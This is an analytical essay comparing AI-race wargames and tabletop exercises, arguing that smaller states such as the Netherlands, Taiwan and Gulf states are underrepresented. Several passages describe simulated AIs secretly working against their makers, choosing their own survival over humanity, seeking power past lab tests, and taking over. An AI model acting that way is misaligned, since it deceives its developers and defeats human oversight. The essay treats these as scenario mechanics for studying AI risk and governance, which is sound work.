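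Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams of two or three. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, with 20 to 60 players each. The other groups included university courses, think tanks, AI companies and two insurance companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included players working in or training for AI development or governance. The Living Library's repost of a Google DeepMind essay also mentions participants from governments.

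### How four teams became two sides

The most consistent pattern was that the teams divided by nationality. Players representing China and Tencent (or Baidu, in some games) spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government had to work harder to win over its companies, which it did in the early turns, often with favours such as lighter regulation. American companies also deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did. Joint organisations had usually formed by the middle of the game. Towards the end, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often settled for a public-private partnership.

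Part of this difference comes from the facilitator's rulings. When an American team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitator could require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in the courts. The rules also required a US election every second turn, with the result depending on a die roll and conditions in the game. A change of president from Democrat to Republican often upset agreements with other states. Designers can build domestic politics into a state when they think it matters, and in this game they did so in detail for one country.

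Once the four teams have formed two blocs, neither side has an uncommitted team left to win over, so the game leaves out the influence that Tran's swing states get from being uncommitted. The American team could announce a worldwide coalition, but it would have to negotiate with the facilitator because no team represents the other countries.

The blocs then tended to race. In quite a few games, the side that was behind launched an attack to stop the leader from finishing. The facilitators grew more worried about this the longer they ran the game. They think the side that is behind feels justified because, without a prior treaty, the other side's success threatens the existence of every state outside the winner's alliance. Those states would presumably include many middle powers. No team in any of the 43 games postponed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns,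 although the facilitator explicitly offered the choice in almost every game.

### Treaties without third parties

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. After the teams sign such an agreement, the facilitator secretly asks each of them whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected.

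In this procedure, verification depends on how much effort the signatories have made, which the facilitator converts into odds. Nobody plays an inspector, so the game cannot show whether the two sides would trust Singapore or Switzerland to inspect, or what an inspector might demand in return. The 43 games included no state that could audit and mediate, so they provide no evidence for or against Tran's argument that great powers will need such states. The high rate of defection is also hard to interpret, because the agreements were between the parties with the most to gain from cheating, and there was no outside government to catch them.

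Games that ended well usually did so because states had coordinated early and built trust over several turns. Players sometimes paused development before AGI to check that their systems were safe, which the facilitators found helpful but perhaps unrealistic. The facilitators also concluded that a good ending often required a treaty guaranteeing that states with opposing ideologies would keep their autonomy, whoever developed AGI first. They added that existing disputes might prevent such a treaty, naming the status of Taiwan, the conflict between the two Koreas, and Russia's attempts to annex its neighbours. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, North Korea and Russia have no regular teams in the game.

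### Taiwan as a prize

Hard power seldom mattered much before the last turns. When it did, the reason was usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. Computing power became a source of conflict in most games. In around a third of the most recent ones (the study does not say how many count as recent), it was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, which led to Chinese forces seizing TSMC's factories. American companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere and progressed much more slowly than before. China gained in some games, if it could restart the captured factories. The designers added a separate mechanism for computing power after a participant asked for one.

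Even so, the facilitators do not regard Taiwan as decisive. Chip supply disruptions tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and they made the teams more suspicious of one another. In one example, China blocks Taiwan's semiconductor exports, American research slows, and the American response reduces global stability even though the fighting does not spread.

These results are plausible and roughly fit what happened to China when it lost access to the best lithography machines. But the facilitator sets the size of each slowdown, so the games reflect what three well-informed people expected a chip crisis to do, and are not independent evidence that a real one would unfold this way.

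The games provide even less information about what Taiwan would do. A Taiwanese team might threaten to disable the factories, move engineers abroad before an attack, or demand a firm American guarantee in return for priority on chips. It might also open talks with Beijing, which would alarm Washington. A facilitator could introduce any of these moves, but would have to think of them while resolving up to eight policy actions and four sets of research decisions each turn. Whether China would gain from an invasion depends on whether it could restart the factories, which depends heavily on whether foreign suppliers keep servicing the machines and delivering the chemicals. The facilitator also makes those decisions for the Dutch, the Japanese and others.

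In the study's games, the seizure of Taiwan seldom settled the AI race. The island had no chance to act for itself in these games, so the study does not show that Taiwan has little influence on how such a race ends.

### Players from middle powers in great-power roles

Most of the games took place in middle powers. The study reports 21 in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, one each in France and Singapore, and eight fully remote. An earlier preprint (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) lists the games by the client's location, so a few groups may have met elsewhere. Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 28 were outside the United States and none was in China. The study does not give the players' nationalities, but many residents of middle powers must have played American or Chinese leaders.

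Most of the players came from the United States and Europe, and they were much more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators doubt that a confident portrayal was necessarily accurate. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other.

The players' backgrounds weaken one of the study's more striking findings. The facilitators report that China usually behaved more predictably and responsibly than the United States, and that its players took AI safety at least as seriously. Over the years they became more accepting of the idea that China might win the race, provided that Western states kept their autonomy. But the people playing China were often British or European and already worried about AI risk, so they may have given China their own priorities. The finding might still be correct, but it would be more convincing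 if Chinese officials had played the role.

The same arrangement wastes knowledge that the players do have. Someone from a ministry in Brussels or Singapore probably has a good idea of how their government would respond to an American ultimatum about chips, but in this game they can use that knowledge only by making suggestions to the facilitator or raising it afterwards.

### Missing companies and missing states

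Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss missing companies much more than missing states when they describe the game's limitations. They write that the game concentrates on very large firms, although small start-ups have produced many of the most innovative systems. Start-ups appear only as shocks that the facilitator introduces. The researchers also found it hard to model the rise of companies that release open models, and they give the French company Mistral as one example. They do not discuss what the French government might do with Mistral.

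They also acknowledge that the players have mostly been young, well-educated and fairly affluent people in Europe and North America. They would like other teams to design and run games about AI in other parts of the world so the results can be compared. In their earlier paper, Avin and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that they built the game around powerful actors, and that role-play could also be adapted to people with little power.

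Running Intelligence Rising convinced its facilitators that reaching the most powerful actors is essential, and that finding and using the key influences on those actors may be the most important task in making AI development responsible. They meant the incentives of governments and developers in general, but a government that controls an input the great powers need is also such an influence, as is one with a large market that can set conditions for entry. If the facilitators' conclusion is right, it is a reason to give some of those governments a team.

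In 2019 the designers deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than they expected, partly to unsettle players, and this accelerated schedule turned out to be closer to reality than their own median forecasts. That is a good reason to take the game's treatment of technology seriously, but it doesn't show whether the designers were equally right about which governments matter.

### Versions since the study

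In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on research into policies for governing the most advanced AI. They had noticed that people playing governments struggled to think of inventive regulation and mostly reacted to problems that had already arisen. A structured set of policies may well help these players, but it adds no new governments to the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues exclude games that used the tree from their study.

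Two years later, the teams had hardly changed. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, published in March 2025, describes four typical teams, made up of governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. If more people turn up, the organisers can add Google or another technology company. So an extra group of players in London or Seoul would probably play another American company. Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work", although a reduced version takes about three hours. Adding another state would leave less time for everything else in the session.

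*agi development role playing game* describes a player-made variant for 8 to 20 people, which grew out of a session with several Dutch student and local groups. It gives each team goals, resources and weaknesses, and adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make advanced AI follow human intentions. It does not add a team for the Netherlands, although that country makes the lithography machines.

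The more flexible formats leave some room for other states. CSER lists five versions of the game, including an online version, a board game and two kinds of free-form play, one for large groups. It also offers to tailor sessions to a client's needs, so a foreign ministry could presumably ask to play as its own country. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen the game since 2022, and its newer projects cover other subjects. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) presents Science 2030, a simulation of the next five years of AI in science, in a session with Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

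A 2026 British documentary with the same title as the game comes closest to adding a third government. Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) describes leaders from the European Union, China and the United States taking part in a war game on AI. Labocine does not say whether they used the game's rules or whether the Europeans played Europe.

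## Three ways to seat smaller states: removal, coalition and invented countries

Like Intelligence Rising, D. Scott Phoenix's AI game The Endgame once had a wider cast. Phoenix gave the European Union a team but later removed it, apparently because its players had little to do. Other designers have kept smaller states in some form. Contrary Sim puts Europe, Britain and various allies into a single team, while a war game that the Dutch government commissioned uses invented countries. Only The Endgame has a published account of actual play, written by one participant.

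### The Endgame and its missing European team

Phoenix is a partner at the venture capital firm Fifty Years and, according to Black Pine Circle's *Scott Phoenix*, used to run Vicarious, an AI and robotics company that Alphabet acquired in 2022. In early 2026 he tried out The Endgame on about 40 people in Berkeley, shortly before he was due to present it to AI executives at a conference. A game designer who attended described the session in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*. Teams of three played OpenAI, the US government, investors ("Capital"), the general public and the AI itself, among others. Anthropic and the Chinese government also had players. Over three rounds the teams made deals and announced actions, and the game master decided what happened.

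By then the EU team had already gone. The playtester never saw the team play and reports only that its players "apparently" found little to do, without saying who they were or what they tried. This is weak evidence, but the game's rules suggest how the players could have had little to do.

Teams in The Endgame had no stock of chips, money or staff to use up, and the rules set no limit on how much a team could do in a round. OpenAI's players could release a new model by announcing that they had done so, and China's players could launch a cyberattack in the same way. Only the players' imagination, their sense of the role and the game master's discretion limited what they did.

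Being free to announce anything does little for a weak team such as Europe's, because most of Europe's leverage consists of things that others need. If the European players had stopped ASML from exporting lithography machines in a game that counts chips, the other teams would eventually have had fewer chips. In The Endgame, OpenAI's players could still have announced their next model, unless the game master remembered the embargo and chose to enforce it. Shutting a company out of the European market would have done just as little harm, because nobody was counting the company's revenue.

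The European players could also have announced their own frontier laboratory without spending any resources, but a sensible game master would probably have ruled this out as unrealistic. When a game has no resource model, a weak team can therefore lose its real strengths while the game master still holds it to its real weaknesses.

The game's subject made this worse. Most of the drama came from new models and conflict between the great powers, and in the Berkeley session the United States and China were at war early on. A team with no models to release and no part in the war has to wait for someone to ask its opinion.

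Having no laboratory cannot be the whole explanation, because the team playing the public had none either. After two rounds of "grumbling and being anxious", its three players attempted some sort of coup against the US government, which was still unresolved when the game ended. The playtester considers this a failure of design, but it shows that a team with no defined powers could still affect the story. The European players may have had a more realistic idea of what their institutions do. Phoenix could have kept them by giving them something the other teams needed. Instead, the version in Berkeley had seats for investors and the public, but for no governments except those of the US and China.

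The episode resembles what Gruetzemacher and colleagues remember from the early sessions of Intelligence Rising. It adds only a little support to their view that extra teams hardly matter, because both games are about who builds the most advanced AI.

### The playtester's redesign

*Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* then proposes a successor to The Endgame. A megagame is a game for many players in many teams. In the megagame *Watch the Skies!*, a single player runs the world's news network and writes hourly reports on what the others are doing. The main change from The Endgame is that teams would spend five resources on their actions. The last column of the table below, which is not part of the proposal, matches each resource to middle powers that hold some of it in reality.

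| Resource | Use in the redesign | Middle powers that could start with some |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Produces chips; slow and expensive to acquire, tied to particular places | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan |
| Infrastructure | Keeps chip factories and computing centres running; needs modest capital and limited talent | United Arab Emirates |
| Compute | Runs existing models and, in large amounts, trains new ones; each laboratory builds or hires its own | European Union, United Arab Emirates |
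| Talent | Trains models, at least at first; may also staff data centres and other businesses | United Kingdom, India |
| Capital | Buys the other resources and stakes in other teams | United Arab Emirates |

Under these rules, an embargo would leave a laboratory short of compute, so the game master would no longer have to remember it. A laboratory needs compute to train a model, compute depends on fabrication, and a team that controls part of the fabrication could ration it or sell it to the highest bidder.

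The five resources suit some middle powers much better than others. A Gulf team would have capital and infrastructure to trade from the first round. None of the five represents access to the European market, but companies in the proposal earn money from sales to consumers and businesses, so a designer could make part of that income depend on European permission. Britain's skill at testing models is harder to fit in. The playtester recognises that states probably need other resources, such as regulatory power and armed forces, and expects to integrate them "somehow".

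The redesign would also seat more states. The playtester lists the United States, China, the European Union, Russia and the Gulf States as possibilities, and suspects that a game with only two states presupposes a conflict between them. The alternative is "a small community of major powers whose alliances may wax and wane". This is a good argument, because if the American and Chinese teams are the only governments, each can gain a state ally only by making peace with the other.

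The treatment of Taiwan is less convincing. The playtester calls fabrication a bottleneck for the entire game and "devastating when lost", and thinks a war over Taiwan would be likely. Yet Taiwan is not among the suggested states, and the playtester leans towards having the organisers run TSMC, reasoning that it would only want to build chips, perhaps expand abroad, and avoid being blown up by China. But TSMC would have a lot to negotiate about. It could offer factories to several countries in return for protection, or decide whose orders to fill first during a shortage. Leaving it to the organisers would repeat what Phoenix did to the EU, but with the owner of the game's most important resource.

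The proposal has a more imaginative solution for another idle team, the players representing the AI. They might begin with little to do but watch, then gain abilities as laboratories release better models, until they become almost unstoppable. A quiet start is acceptable if the players know they will have more to do later. The same approach could work for a middle power whose leverage takes years to build, provided the game lasts long enough.

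The playtester is undecided about how teams should win. One option is to give each team its own published victory conditions, and everyone else would lose if the AI met its conditions. This would help a European team, which could then succeed without building the most powerful AI. The other option is to have no winners and see what happens, which the playtester finds more scientific but less satisfying to play. The proposal contains no results, but the playtester hoped to test the design around Toronto in mid-2026.

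### Contrary Sim: many governments in one team

The playtester complained that it makes little sense for the Capital team in The Endgame to give three players a shared pool of money, because investors want different things. This complaint applies with more force to governments, and Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim*, a game for a company retreat, combines many governments.

It has five teams. Two represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent AI laboratories modelled on OpenAI and Anthropic. The fifth combines the European Commission, Britain's AI Security Institute (under its former name, the AI Safety Institute) and "a coalition of allied nations" that are not named in the rules. This team has the EU AI Act and the authority to regulate, but no frontier laboratory and little compute. Contrary Research describes its power as "norms, standards, and coalition building".

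The setting borrows from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. China steals the files of a leading American model early in 2027, and AGI arrives by the middle of the year. By the end, the most advanced AI is secretly working against its makers, and the Pentagon is drawing up plans to bomb Chinese data centres. Players can change this course through their actions. No event on the timeline involves a European government.

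A round has five stages:

1. The players get 30 seconds to read an update on the state of the world.
2. All the teams negotiate openly for two minutes.
3. Teams then have two minutes for private conversations, in which they can make side deals or plan to break their public promises.
4. Each team has two minutes to submit between one and three actions, written in its own words and hidden from the others.
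5. An AI game master, meaning a language model that acts as adjudicator, processes all the actions together, describes the results and gives each team private feedback.

The coalition can submit as many actions as the American team and phrase them just as freely. Formally, this gives it close to a full action space. The game has no dice, so outcomes depend entirely on what the language model predicts a European regulation or a Dutch embargo would achieve.

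The coalition has little time to negotiate, and the game simulates too short a period for some of its actions to take effect. The fixed stages take six and a half minutes per round, or 39 minutes over six rounds, although the host controls when each stage ends and could presumably allow more time. Players representing the Commission, a British research institute and an unspecified group of allies have two minutes to agree on their actions and write them down, which is hardly enough to play out a disagreement between Paris and Warsaw. Each round is supposed to cover about six months, but the game runs from the middle of 2026 to the middle of 2028, so the six rounds average four months each. European approval for a new data centre takes about twice as long as the two years the game simulates. A refusal to maintain lithography machines could have an effect within a round or two, if the players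 thought of it.

Contrary Sim improves most on Intelligence Rising in its scoring. Teams have different goals, and each has four private scores between 0 and 100, which the AI game master adjusts after every round. The coalition wins by establishing enforceable global rules for AI, staying economically relevant and preventing any single actor from dominating, so it can do well without training a model. Each team also has a secret objective, which the organisers reveal at the end along with all the scores.

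The scores are less independent than they look, because the team with the highest combined score wins. The language model therefore has to judge a gain in global governance on the same scale as a Chinese gain in compute, and if it scores one more generously than the other, that bias affects the ranking. The victory condition also sets out how the coalition's players should behave, so if they propose a treaty in the second round, they are only following their instructions. The behavioural definition of a middle power has the same drawback.

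Merging the governments hides most of the bargaining among them. France could hold out over Pax Silica, the Dutch could set their own policy on ASML's export licences, and Britain might not want to risk its early access to American models for a European regulation. In Contrary Sim these interests belong to one team with one set of scores, so nobody gains by defecting. The members also have very different powers. The Commission can fine a company, while the British institute can examine a model but cannot sign a treaty or order an embargo.

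The merger strengthens the coalition by giving its members a common position automatically, whereas real governments spend months negotiating one and often fail. It also weakens the coalition, because the members share at most three actions, while a single American laboratory has three of its own. Any ally that supplies memory chips or lithography machines is also absorbed into a team whose description mentions neither. One sample action in the rules even targets the allies, by imposing emergency controls on chip exports "to China and allied nations".

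Contrary Research could easily have included some of the internal conflict. In the George Mason exercise on the Baltic, members of a joint team hid their national goals from each other, whereas in Contrary Research's game the whole team shares the secret objective. Giving the British player a private reason to protect the relationship with Washington would add one line of text, though the players would also need more than two minutes to act on it.

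Contrary Research has published the rules but no results, so nobody outside the retreat can tell whether the coalition's players were busier than Phoenix's Europeans. Under the rules, every action involves a trade-off, but only a record of play could show whether the language model applied one to each move.

### The REAIM war game: invented countries

The Netherlands and South Korea hosted a summit on military AI, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), in February 2023. It drew 2,000 people from 100 countries, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2023). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries commissioned a war game for the summit, and the game's designers set out the rules in a 47-page magazine (de Nooijer and Stolk, in *REAIM War Game*). The players were students, and the game was meant to teach them what AI can and cannot do in the military domain.

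The two player states are the Republic of Korbash and the Kingdom of Idaska. Korbash has the world's largest economy and most advanced armed forces, and Idaska is the fast-rising rival. Stolk and de Nooijer (2023) call them "great powers" in *REAIM*, a one-page summary for a wargaming conference. The other teams are two multinational companies, an international NGO, a drug cartel, an Arctic separatist movement and a collective of hackers. The game needs at least 24 players and four hours, and takes up to about 50 people.

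Play takes place in three theatres at once, each with its own board and facilitators. The theatres are Sago, an unaligned city state of 20 million people; New Guigo, a resource-rich Arctic region; and cyberspace. A state divides its players among the three and has a central government to coordinate them. An assistant to the facilitator in each theatre passes on news of events that affect the other theatres.

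#### How a turn works

The game has three turns, each representing six to twelve months. In the planning phase, teams collect money and units, negotiate with each other and trade access to AI capabilities. States and companies can also pay for research, which has a 40 to 80 percent chance of success. The chance rises by ten percentage points for every other team that already has the capability, and by another ten if two or more teams work together, up to the 80 percent limit. These bonuses help latecomers and partners, so they would suit a middle power well, but no middle power has a team.

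At the end of the planning phase, teams place their units face up on the boards of Sago and New Guigo. Each unit's AI capabilities are written on its back and stay secret until the team uses them. States, companies and the hackers can also hand in up to two written orders for cyberspace, which the facilitators carry out anonymously.

In the execution phase, each team at a physical board gives one order, and then a second. Korbash always goes first and Idaska second, followed by the companies, the NGO and finally the cartel or the separatists. The teams argue over each order as in a matrix game. The facilitator then sets the chance of success in steps of ten percent, and the team rolls a ten-sided die. With a 60 percent chance, it needs a six or less. A roll well below the target brings additional benefits, and a roll well above it brings additional harm. A zero counts as ten, the worst result,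 and the player must then roll again. Half the possible results of this second roll cause a serious mishap, such as a fatal error in an AI system, so any order has a 5 percent chance of ending in one.

Game control, the group that oversees all three boards, then updates two measures. Stability describes how peaceful and well governed a society is. Support describes whom the local population trusts to be in charge. The game then jumps ahead, by three to five years according to the conference summary, and more powerful AI capabilities become available. Cyberspace resets each turn, while conquests and successful investments stay on the maps.

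#### Unequal objectives, and a small state without players

Every team has its own objectives, which the rules describe as asymmetric and hidden. The magazine gives broad versions for everyone to read and leaves the details to separate briefings. The separatists want a sovereign state, the cartel wants to control Sago, the companies want profits, and the NGO wants to broker an international agreement on military AI. The two great powers have the same broad objectives. Each wants more of New Guigo's resources and wants to bring Sago into its sphere of influence. Idaska's objectives also include dominance over Idaska, which is a copying error.

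Sago is the game's closest equivalent to a middle power. It has a high-tech economy, a skilled workforce and a useful location, and it stays unaligned because it profits from being courted by both sides. It resembles what Tran calls a technological swing state and, to some extent, Singapore. Game control plays Sago's government, which has no place in the turn sequence, while Korbash can give up to six orders a turn across the three theatres and the cartel can give two. The game measures support in Sago only for Korbash, Idaska and the cartel, so the city's government cannot gain or lose the trust of its own people.

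Two middle powers, the Netherlands and South Korea, hosted a summit to negotiate rules for military AI, but in the game for that summit an NGO does the negotiating. The NGO has a third of a company's starting income, cannot do its own research and cannot submit orders for cyberspace. Governments have carried the real process forward. HCSS's *GC REAIM at the REAIM 2026 Summit* (2026) reports that more than 40 states signed the 2026 summit's final document. A student playing the NGO would learn how hard it is to persuade two great powers, but not what the Dutch or Korean foreign ministry can do that an NGO cannot.

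#### What fiction makes possible

The magazine says only that its content is fictional and any resemblance to current affairs is coincidental, but invented countries have clear advantages for a host government. Korbash obstructs international law, fights "wars of choice" and, according to its critics, once paid hackers to steal its rival's secrets. The Dutch foreign ministry could hardly have printed such claims about a named ally in a magazine for a diplomatic summit.

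Invented countries also give players some freedom. A student from Seoul or The Hague can order an attack on a power grid without appearing to speak for a real government, and nobody can object that the real country would never do it. The designers also mixed features of real states, so players cannot simply imitate a president they have seen on television. Korbash resembles the United States in its wealth and its war on drugs, but one party has governed it for about 70 of the past 100 years. Idaska is catching up economically, as China has, but it is a constitutional monarchy that rebuilt itself with help from the countries that defeated it. Mixing features in this way could reduce a problem noticed by the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, where Westerners played a China they knew only from a distance.

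Invented countries also let a designer focus on one factor. *Peacegaming*, a page from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes SIGNAL, a board game in which each player acts for a "hypothetical nation" with economic, military and diplomatic means. The aim is to study how the weapons available affect decisions in a crisis. If the countries were real, players' opinions of them would also affect those decisions.

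Because Sago is invented, the game cannot test any real country's leverage. The designers gave Sago harbours and engineers, and could equally have given it the only factory for advanced chips. A Korean official would learn from Sago how it feels to be courted by two rivals, but not whether Washington would withdraw Samsung's waivers. This may not matter for teaching, but it matters a great deal for planning.

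No results are available from the REAIM game either. De Nooijer and Stolk describe what they want players to understand. On its page about the summit, the Dutch government reports a joint call to action by the governments present but does not mention the game. It is unknown whether any NGO team got its agreement, or whether either great power won Sago over.

### The same offer in each game

Suppose the United States (or Korbash) offers one smaller state plenty of advanced chips if it abandons a joint project with its neighbours. In The Endgame, the American players would have to make this offer to the game master, because no smaller state has a team.

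In Contrary Sim, the American players could use one of their three actions to make the offer to Britain. The language model would then decide whether Britain accepts, even though players representing a British institute are in the room. Those players could submit an action refusing any such offer, but only if they anticipated it, because all actions are secret until the model has ruled on them.

Korbash could make its offer to Sago openly, and the other teams could argue about whether it should work. The facilitator would turn their arguments into a percentage chance of success, and Korbash would roll the die. Of these designs, only the proposed megagame might let a smaller state's own players answer an offer. If Washington offered the Gulf States chips, their players could accept, ask for more, or tell the Chinese team about the offer.

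## The AI Futures Project exercise: Europe in a race that lasts months

Contrary Research borrowed its timeline from *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also runs a tabletop exercise. Daniel Kokotajlo, who previously worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, leads the nonprofit. Europe's place in the exercise varies. At least one session had a European player, an early one had a single player for NATO and America's allies, and one public listing mentions neither. Play begins so close to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) that a European player has only months to achieve anything.

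### How a session runs

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The organisers have run it more than 30 times, and players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen the model's weights and is running its own copy. Most sessions end with superintelligence. All sessions include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have ended in a third world war.

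In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen people. Two of them played the US president and the president's chief of staff, one man played the entire AI safety community, and Adler played the AI. Each half-hour round covered a few months, in which AI advanced at the pace forecast in *AI 2027* and Adler's character became more capable. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's goals, and the result was a character that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity.

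Few of the detailed rules are public. The organisers posted *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* to find a developer for a version in which language models could play the other characters. In response, one volunteer asked for a write-up of the exercise and complained of finding "precious little mechanical information". *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, a listing for a local session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, briefly summarises the rules. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions, and rolls dice when the outcome is truly uncertain. Players are asked to act as their character realistically would. A participant in another session, which lasted more than six hours, felt that the game master's quick, improvised rulings limited what inventive strategies could achieve.

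The exercise and the scenario also influence each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, and the Montréal organisers recommend the scenario as background reading for new players. If Europe did little in the early sessions, that may have led *AI 2027* to give it a smaller part and later players to expect less of it. Contrary Sim could inherit the same expectation. Agreement among these games is therefore weak evidence that Europe would be unimportant in reality.

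### The allies' seat

In November 2024 Kokotajlo ran an early version of the exercise, set in 2026, at a conference. Mowshowitz, who played the head of OpenAI, recalls in *AI 92 Behind the Curve* (2024) a running joke in which the "NATO and US Allies" player kept pointing out how those countries had chosen to make themselves mostly irrelevant. The allies made those choices, such as how much computing power to build, before the game began, so a player who joins at the start of the crisis cannot change them.

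The Montréal listing has roles for the US government, a leading AI company and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Whoever plays Reality speaks for everyone else, so a Canadian official at the session could not play Canada.

Europe did have a player in a variant called "Optimal China", but that player had to behave roughly as people expect the real Europe to behave. The organisers made China unusually cautious and competent. The result is therefore some evidence about a better Chinese government, but very little about what a better European one could do.

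### A cautious America and a cautious China

One participant played both Optimal China and a variant similar to "Plan A", in which the US government is much more competent and worried about AI than the participant expects it to be. In that variant, the US led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In Optimal China, the Chinese government had those qualities instead and considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. It failed to get a treaty, and the AIs won easily.

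The participant attributes this to the two governments' very different prospects without a deal. The United States could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover, so in Plan A China would accept almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. In Optimal China, neither Washington nor the leading laboratory cared about that risk, and China had nothing else to offer them.

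A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose each side values the whole future at 100 points and gets nothing if it loses the race or if AI takes over. Let *p* be a side's chance of winning the race and *r* its own estimate of the risk of a takeover. Racing is then worth 100 × *p* × (1 − *r*) points to that side, so it should reject any deal that offers less. The room for a deal is whatever remains after both sides have received their minimum.

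| Situation | US minimum | Chinese minimum | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US has a 90% chance of winning and sees a 50% risk; China sees 20% | 45 | 8 | 47 |
| US has a 90% chance and sees no risk; China sees 50% | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| The same, but chip suppliers cut the US chance to 60% | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| US has a 90% chance but comes to see a 20% risk; China sees 50% | 72 | 5 | 23 |

Caution about a takeover lowers a side's minimum in proportion to its chance of winning. If China went from seeing no risk of a takeover to being certain of one, its minimum would fall by only 10 points, whereas the same change in Washington would lower the American minimum by 90. With only five points of room for a deal, a small loss from pausing or some doubt about Chinese compliance would prevent one.

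A middle power with no chance of winning the race can create room for a deal by reducing the leader's chance of winning or by convincing the leader that the risk is real, but not by being cautious itself. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan might reduce the leader's chance by withholding equipment or chips, and Britain might convince the leader of the risk by testing models. In Optimal China, the American laboratories' own tests missed that the AI was seeking power because they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct. An independent tester might have looked for something else, although the participant doubts that anyone has good tests for power-seeking or persuasion.

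### Why Brazil said no

In the Plan A session, China answered the American proposal with its own, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. Their refusal is believable. Under the export rule of November 2026, American exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, so Washington could punish Brazil quickly. Staying close to the likely winner is also a recognised strategy for weaker states.

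But Brazil's support would hardly have changed what either great power could expect without a deal, because it would have given China's terms more legitimacy without slowing American AI research or improving China's chance of winning the race. A refusal by Brazil is therefore weak evidence of how the Netherlands or South Korea would respond, or of what their support would be worth to Beijing. Both countries have more to offer than Brazil and closer security ties with the United States.

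The facilitator, rather than a player representing Brazil, may have made the decision. The participant does not mention a Brazilian player, and in the Montréal format the facilitator plays the rest of the world. If the Plan A session worked the same way, the facilitator assumed that Brazil would be afraid. A player representing Brazil might also have refused, or might have first asked China for chips and a trade guarantee, then taken the offer to Washington to try to get a better one.

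### One session of each

The comparison is based on one session of each variant. If the humans had a 50 percent chance of winning each session, they would still win in Plan A and lose in Optimal China 25 percent of the time. The sessions illustrate the argument about bargaining power more than they test it, but that argument is stronger than the comparison because it follows from the American lead and would make sense without a game.

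The AIs' goals also depend on chance. In Optimal China, the AI player drew them from a range of good and bad goals and got an AI that sought power within some ethical limits. Mowshowitz thinks the 2024 session ended well only because a die roll gave the AIs almost ideal values. The players had agreed on a pause, but it was too loose to have worked. A lucky roll could also have saved everyone in Optimal China, even though the treaty failed.

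Kokotajlo thinks China could have played more aggressively. The organisers accept that China's position is difficult but would like to run the game again with China pushing harder for an early deal. They have encouraged people to write their own variants. An obvious one would be "Optimal Europe", in which the European player is as worried and capable as China was in this game. The organisers would have to run it several times, alongside sessions with the ordinary Europe, to learn whether a different Europe changes anything.

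### Nine months to superintelligence

Optimal China starts about nine months before superintelligence, which the participant thinks gave China too little time to act. Europe could do even less in that time. Approval for a new European data centre takes about five times as long, and Britain expects its talks on a Manchester Compact to run through 2027. If the Dutch government halted exports of lithography machines on the first day, the game would end before chipmakers felt much of a shortage.

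Some actions could still matter within nine months. The fastest ways to apply pressure through the supply chain are to withhold chips, memory, chemicals or maintenance of ASML's machines, and a European player controls only the maintenance. Washington can act faster than any of these suppliers. A later section calculates how the time available changes each country's leverage.

The AI Futures Project starts its exercise late because it regards April 2027 as the last point in its scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. It also thinks major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an AI that can do the work of a research engineer, and that governments will consider extreme moves after that. Starting late is a sensible way to keep a four-hour session on the decisions that interest the organisers. But the American government was already restricting foreigners' access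 to models and choosing which companies could use them in the summer of 2026, well before the game begins. The exercise therefore leaves out the period, years before a crisis, when middle powers have to decide how to respond to such measures.

A successful pause would give them some of this time back. The organisers also set out Plan A in a written scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan as recommending "an international deal between all major world powers". Ten years is long enough to build data centres, train inspectors and negotiate a treaty, so Europe would have much more to do after the deal than in the nine months before it. A game that ends when the great powers sign would miss most of Europe's contribution.

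### Compute as a measure of influence

In Optimal China, an AI's influence depended heavily on how much compute it ran on. One organiser said the AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same instructions and worked towards the company's goals. These AIs made up 20 percent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest AI factions controlled roughly 90 percent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. The organiser therefore thinks it is reasonable to treat the world as one to four AI factions, plus many minor AIs that can cause trouble and raise warnings but have no significant power.

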